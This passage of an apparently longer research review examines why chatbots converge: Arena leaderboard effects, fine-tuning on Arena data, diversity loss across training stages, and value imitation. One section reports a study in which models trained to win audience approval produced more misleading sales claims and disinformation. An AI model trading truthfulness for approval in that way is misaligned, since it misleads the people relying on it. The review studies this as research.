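| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 1,436 | 1.89 |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | 1,305 | 1.41 |

The four models show no clear relationship between Arena score and conformity, but four are far too few to tell whether one exists. Granite is about as conformist as Claude Opus 5.5 despite an Arena score 202 points lower, though Granite's census score covers only 31 of the 96 categories.

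Even a strong correlation across all 105 models would be hard to interpret, because the most conformist models in the census are mainly heavily trained assistants from large developers. These models tend to be more capable, and their developers can afford more testing, both of which help them do well on Arena regardless of conformity.

Timing doesn't help much either, because there is almost no period before Arena to compare. The earliest models that Patel and colleagues tested came out in March 2023, and Arena began collecting votes that April. Over the same three years, developers also gathered more feedback from their own users, trained more on text written by other models and introduced reasoning models. Any of these changes could have produced the same trend.

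It would be better to compare developers by how much they use Arena than by how well their models rank. For every release, researchers would need Arena's records of how many private variants the developer had tested and how many conversations it had received beforehand. They could then check whether a developer's models became more like its rivals' after it began to use the site heavily, compared with models of similar size and ability from developers that used it little. They should compare each new model only with rival models already on the market, since its developer can't have copied later ones.

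It would also matter which features became more alike. Voters notice length, layout and tone, but few are likely to care whether a chatbot's example of a tree is an oak or an elm. The votes would be a plausible cause if heavy users of Arena converged on little besides the features that voters reward, but something else they share would be a better explanation if they converged just as much on examples of trees and tools. The strong agreement in the census already suggests that at least some of the similarity in content comes from something other than the votes.

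Arena's rule changes offer another test. Style control had become the default for chat by August 2025, which gave developers tuning their models to the published rank less reason to keep making answers longer. If answers stopped growing soon afterwards at the developers that tested most on Arena, but kept growing at the others, that would be much better evidence of the leaderboard's influence than a resemblance between finished models. Researchers would need to allow for the cost of long answers, which gives every developer a reason to shorten them. They would also need to allow for developers that train directly on the votes, because style control changes only the scores.

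## Training experiments on the causes of likeness

To find out why chatbots resemble one another, researchers have trained copies of one model on different data and compared the results. Singh and colleagues did this with Arena's data and found that training on it made a model much better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. They did not measure whether it also made the model more like its rivals. Experiments with other data suggest that models from different developers share many ideas before preference tuning, which may matter more for how they present those ideas.

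### Fine-tuning on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues started with a small base model from Cohere, which had 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. They used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions, each trained on about 166,000 examples. The share of examples taken from Arena battles was zero for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The other examples came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

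Each version then answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters had judged as GPT-4o did, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of a little over 200 Arena points. About three quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of Arena data, or roughly 50,000 examples. Arena has publicly released more battles than that, so even a developer without privileged access could try something similar.

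Singh and colleagues describe the result as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, and that a gain on it is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". This is a fair objection to the size of the gain. Arena-Hard's close correlation with the public ranking comes from comparing whole models, many of them far apart in strength, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o and human voters would respond similarly to a model trained on this particular data. Such a model might have picked up habits that the AI judge rates more highly than people do.

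The experiment is still useful evidence despite this objection. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is only about 4 percentage points, and the prompts did come from Arena's visitors. Visitors also repeat prompts. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates from the prompts that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, the number of prompts fell by 20% on average. Training on old Arena prompts should therefore help a model with new ones, though the size of the gain is unknown.

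Singh and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because they did not tune the training settings. That is plausible for their own model, but a developer that starts with a much stronger model might gain less because there is less room to improve.

They also read the MMLU scores, which changed little, as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. MMLU can't settle that because it is a multiple-choice test, and practice at open-ended conversation could improve a model's answers for everybody without raising its MMLU score. A better check would be to compare the three versions on another crowd's prompts, with that crowd as judges.

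The experiment varied only the total amount of Arena data, so it cannot separate the effects of the prompts, answers and verdicts that make up each battle. This is the main difficulty in using it to explain likeness between models. The model may have improved because it practised on the right kinds of question, and it may also have learned from the style of the example answers. If rivals' models had written those answers, copying them would make models more alike even if the votes had no influence. Training one copy of the model on the winning answers and another on the losing answers to the same prompts would help to isolate the effect of the votes.

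### When ideas become alike

Some developers publish a copy of a model after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage its answers become repetitive. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used such copies from two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with two sizes of each. They collected 50 answers from each copy to each of the 100 open-ended requests from "Artificial Hivemind".

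After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's own answers was already above 0.7 for most requests. Preference tuning raised it only modestly, as did a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Answers with different ideas can also score above 0.7, so the comparison between stages is more informative than the score.

Fortier and colleagues then tried to plant ideas in a model. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which taught it the format "[topic] is a [image]" without mentioning any of the five topics they would test. When asked for metaphors about those topics, the model produced one image clearly more often than any other for four of them (time, nostalgia, doubt and language) and more varied images for hope.

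Next they added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When they used its sixth most common image, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model didn't learn food images from a single example. After training on one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It learned the sandwich image only when the training data included five to seven copies.

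They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared preference but not introduce one. Their own test suggests this is too strong, because seven copies among about a thousand examples were enough to introduce a very odd idea. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples. If a rival's model wrote many of them, the images it uses most often could easily appear more than seven times.

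Still, some agreement between models exists before fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues began a prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", base models from three developers repeatedly produced the same few metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but the most common metaphor for nostalgia was different in each model.

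*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar sequence. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning settles the model into one of the answer patterns already present in the base model, and preference tuning then concentrates its output on a few answers within that pattern.

### Agreement with other developers' models

A model can repeat its own answers without resembling other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight of its attempts, although most models name apple as the fruit. Parikh's test is therefore more relevant, because he scored each training stage of three open models against the answers of the 105 models in his one-word census, with a lower score meaning closer agreement.

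| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning was by far the largest step towards the other models. The later stages brought the two OLMo models slightly closer to them and moved Tülu slightly away.

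Part of the first step is learning to answer, since a base model may continue the text instead. To account for this, Parikh checked which of the other models' top answers each base model assigned the highest probability. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. In most categories, then, the preference existed before the model learned to give that answer reliably.

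"Serendipity" is the models' usual answer when they are asked to pick a word, but the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Preference tuning then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The word appeared in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, an invented tool for generating random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats the link between the fine-tuning data and the model's answers as a correlation. The two smaller models never gave the answer at any stage.

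### Why one study blames preference tuning

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to preference tuning instead. Liu tested Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, at three stages of training, asking it the same 200 questions ten times at each stage. All ten answers fell into one group for 0% of the questions with the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after preference tuning.

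Those percentages amount to none, three and eight questions. The average number of groups per question, a fuller measure, fell by almost the same amount at both stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. For Tülu 3, Liu found one question out of 200 with a single group after all its training. The results support the view that preference tuning contributes to likeness, but they don't show that it is the main cause.

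Liu's measure also differs from the others because it groups answers that share enough pairs of neighbouring letters. It can therefore separate answers that express the same idea in different words. Fortier and colleagues measured similarity of meaning, and Parikh measured agreement with other models, which Liu's test did not cover. Liu's test limited answers to 40 tokens. In a separate check on Qwen3-14B, raising that limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%.

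Differences in training data may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 7B that began from the same base model and measured how much their outputs varied in meaning on 15 kinds of task. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

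| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that relying on so few sources caused Think's large early loss of variety, which left little for preference tuning to remove. Instruct began from the fine-tuned copy of Think but then learned from a broader set of examples, including answers from several OpenAI models. It regained some variety, then lost it again in preference tuning.

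Asking which stage is responsible is therefore partly misleading, because the answer depends on what data the developer trains the model on at each stage. The preference data here included comparisons judged by GPT models, so even Instruct's 23% loss is weak evidence about the effect of public votes.

Some loss of variety is worthwhile. On tasks with a correct answer, part of the loss came from removing mistakes. Stories also got better as they became more alike. An AI judge preferred the stories of Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time.

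### When models learn values from other models

The values that models express show a similar pattern, with a clearer role for imitation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families on two public datasets. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

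Two datasets designed to teach models to follow instructions had different effects on the models' stances. WildChat contains real people's conversations with chatbots, many of them with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Models trained on it became more neutral. The probability that a small Llama model would answer neutrally on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase very early in training. Alpaca, an artificial dataset, had mostly supportive examples, and training on it made the same Llama model 15 points more supportive.

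Llama and Qwen models moved in the same direction when they learned from the same data, without any votes. This is the closest these studies come to showing that rival developers' models can become alike.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference tuning to the fine-tuned models. Their conclusion that the models' values changed little or not at all slightly overstates their results. With UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, one method increased support on climate change by 27 points and another by 20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Changes on abortion and immigration were smaller, at 2 to 18 points.

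The researchers attribute the generally modest effect to the usual datasets, where preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone and writing style, and seldom in values. This explanation is useful for thinking about Arena. When the researchers wrote new pairs with opposing values, preference tuning could change a model's stance considerably. One tuning method made a Llama model 53 points more supportive of immigration, but another had no effect because it keeps the model close to its starting point.

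Most Arena battles probably resemble the usual datasets in this respect, because rival models' answers already tend to express similar values. A model trained on votes from these battles would then learn more about presentation than about values. Battles in which only one model refuses are a likely exception, because those answers differ in values.

### Training for an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how training a model to win over an audience affects its honesty. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 characters simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. The model was then trained on the majority's choice. In the version shown below, it was also trained to predict the audience's comments.

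GPT-4o then looked for faults in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. The instructions had told the models to stay truthful.

| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91%, 1.27% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70%, 7.23% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69%, 29.87% | 23.02%, 24.97% |
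| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66%, 4.79% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60%, 1.86% | 0.98%, 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which rose 189%, from about 17 posts to 49. One of these posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the source article reported at least 78. Llama's posts, by contrast, became more accurate.

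The trained models gained only a little popularity, winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only 50.5%, so a loss of honesty didn't always increase approval much. People did share some of the artificial audience's preferences, choosing the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches.

El and Zou show that training a model for approval can reward false statements when the audience cannot check them. Arena's voters often cannot check a model's claims either. But exaggeration helps an advertisement more than it helps an answer to a visitor's question, and some visitors know enough to catch a mistake. The experiment is stronger evidence that training for approval can damage honesty than it is of how much Arena's votes damage it.

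It also allows a rough check on likeness, since models from two developers learned to please the same kind of audience. The gap between their rates of disinformation in social media posts shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 0.7. The gap changed little for the other four faults, and for one of them, populist rhetoric, it grew from 3.7 to 4.9 points. These five rates capture only a small part of how two models resemble each other, but they show no general convergence.

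### Weighing the causes

Shared pretraining text is the best-supported explanation for agreement on simple ideas. Base models from different developers already favour many of the same words and images, and voters have had no chance to influence them directly. However, recent web text contains much chatbot writing, so a base model may have learned some of these preferences from earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to behave like an assistant.

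Later training can also undo much of the agreement between models. DeepSeek's V3.2 and V3-0324 descend from the same base model, but V3.2 agrees with other models far less often in Parikh's census, so the difference must come from training after the base.

Imitation has the most direct experimental support as a cause of similar values, because the models' stances changed when Bhatia and colleagues changed the example answers. It is also consistent with the sharp loss of variety in the version of OLMo with two teacher models. But learning from other models doesn't always produce conformity. Parikh notes that DeepSeek's V3.2, which is unconventional, also has model-written reasoning in its training lineage.

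The evidence that shared reward models and AI judges make models alike is weaker. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each example, and found that reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well where individual tastes differed. If many developers rely on such judges, they may all train towards one idea of a good answer. This is plausible, but none of the training-stage studies changed the judge while holding everything else fixed. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of likeness between models remain unclear, and suggest shared data or contamination with other models' writing as possible causes.

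Formatting and ideas may become uniform at different stages of training. Fortier and colleagues noticed more bold text in sample answers after the final stage, when the ideas had already become repetitive. In the Think version of OLMo, reinforcement learning made the wording more uniform but slightly increased the variety of meaning. Preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style, so models can learn most from preference tuning about length, layout and tone, which Arena's voters also reward.

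These studies do not show that the votes standardised formatting. The final training stage in these open models rewards checkable answers and does not use human preferences, so something else must have caused the extra bold text. The studies also did not measure whether different developers' formatting became more alike at each stage.

All the models that researchers tracked stage by stage were open and fairly small, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Leading developers have larger models, private data and more elaborate methods, and they may repeat or combine stages that these studies treat as separate. The importance of supervised fine-tuning may not be confined to small models, since Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini. It would still be a mistake to apply the studies' percentages to a leading chatbot.

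Researchers could run a more direct experiment with open models and Arena's public battles. They could give base models from several developers the same supervised fine-tuning, then tune one set on Arena's votes, a second on a different crowd's votes and a third on Arena's battles with the verdicts shuffled. If the models in the first set became more alike than those in the third, the votes would be responsible, because both sets would have trained on the same prompts and answers. The second set would show whether Arena's crowd has a distinct effect or any large group of voters would have the same one.
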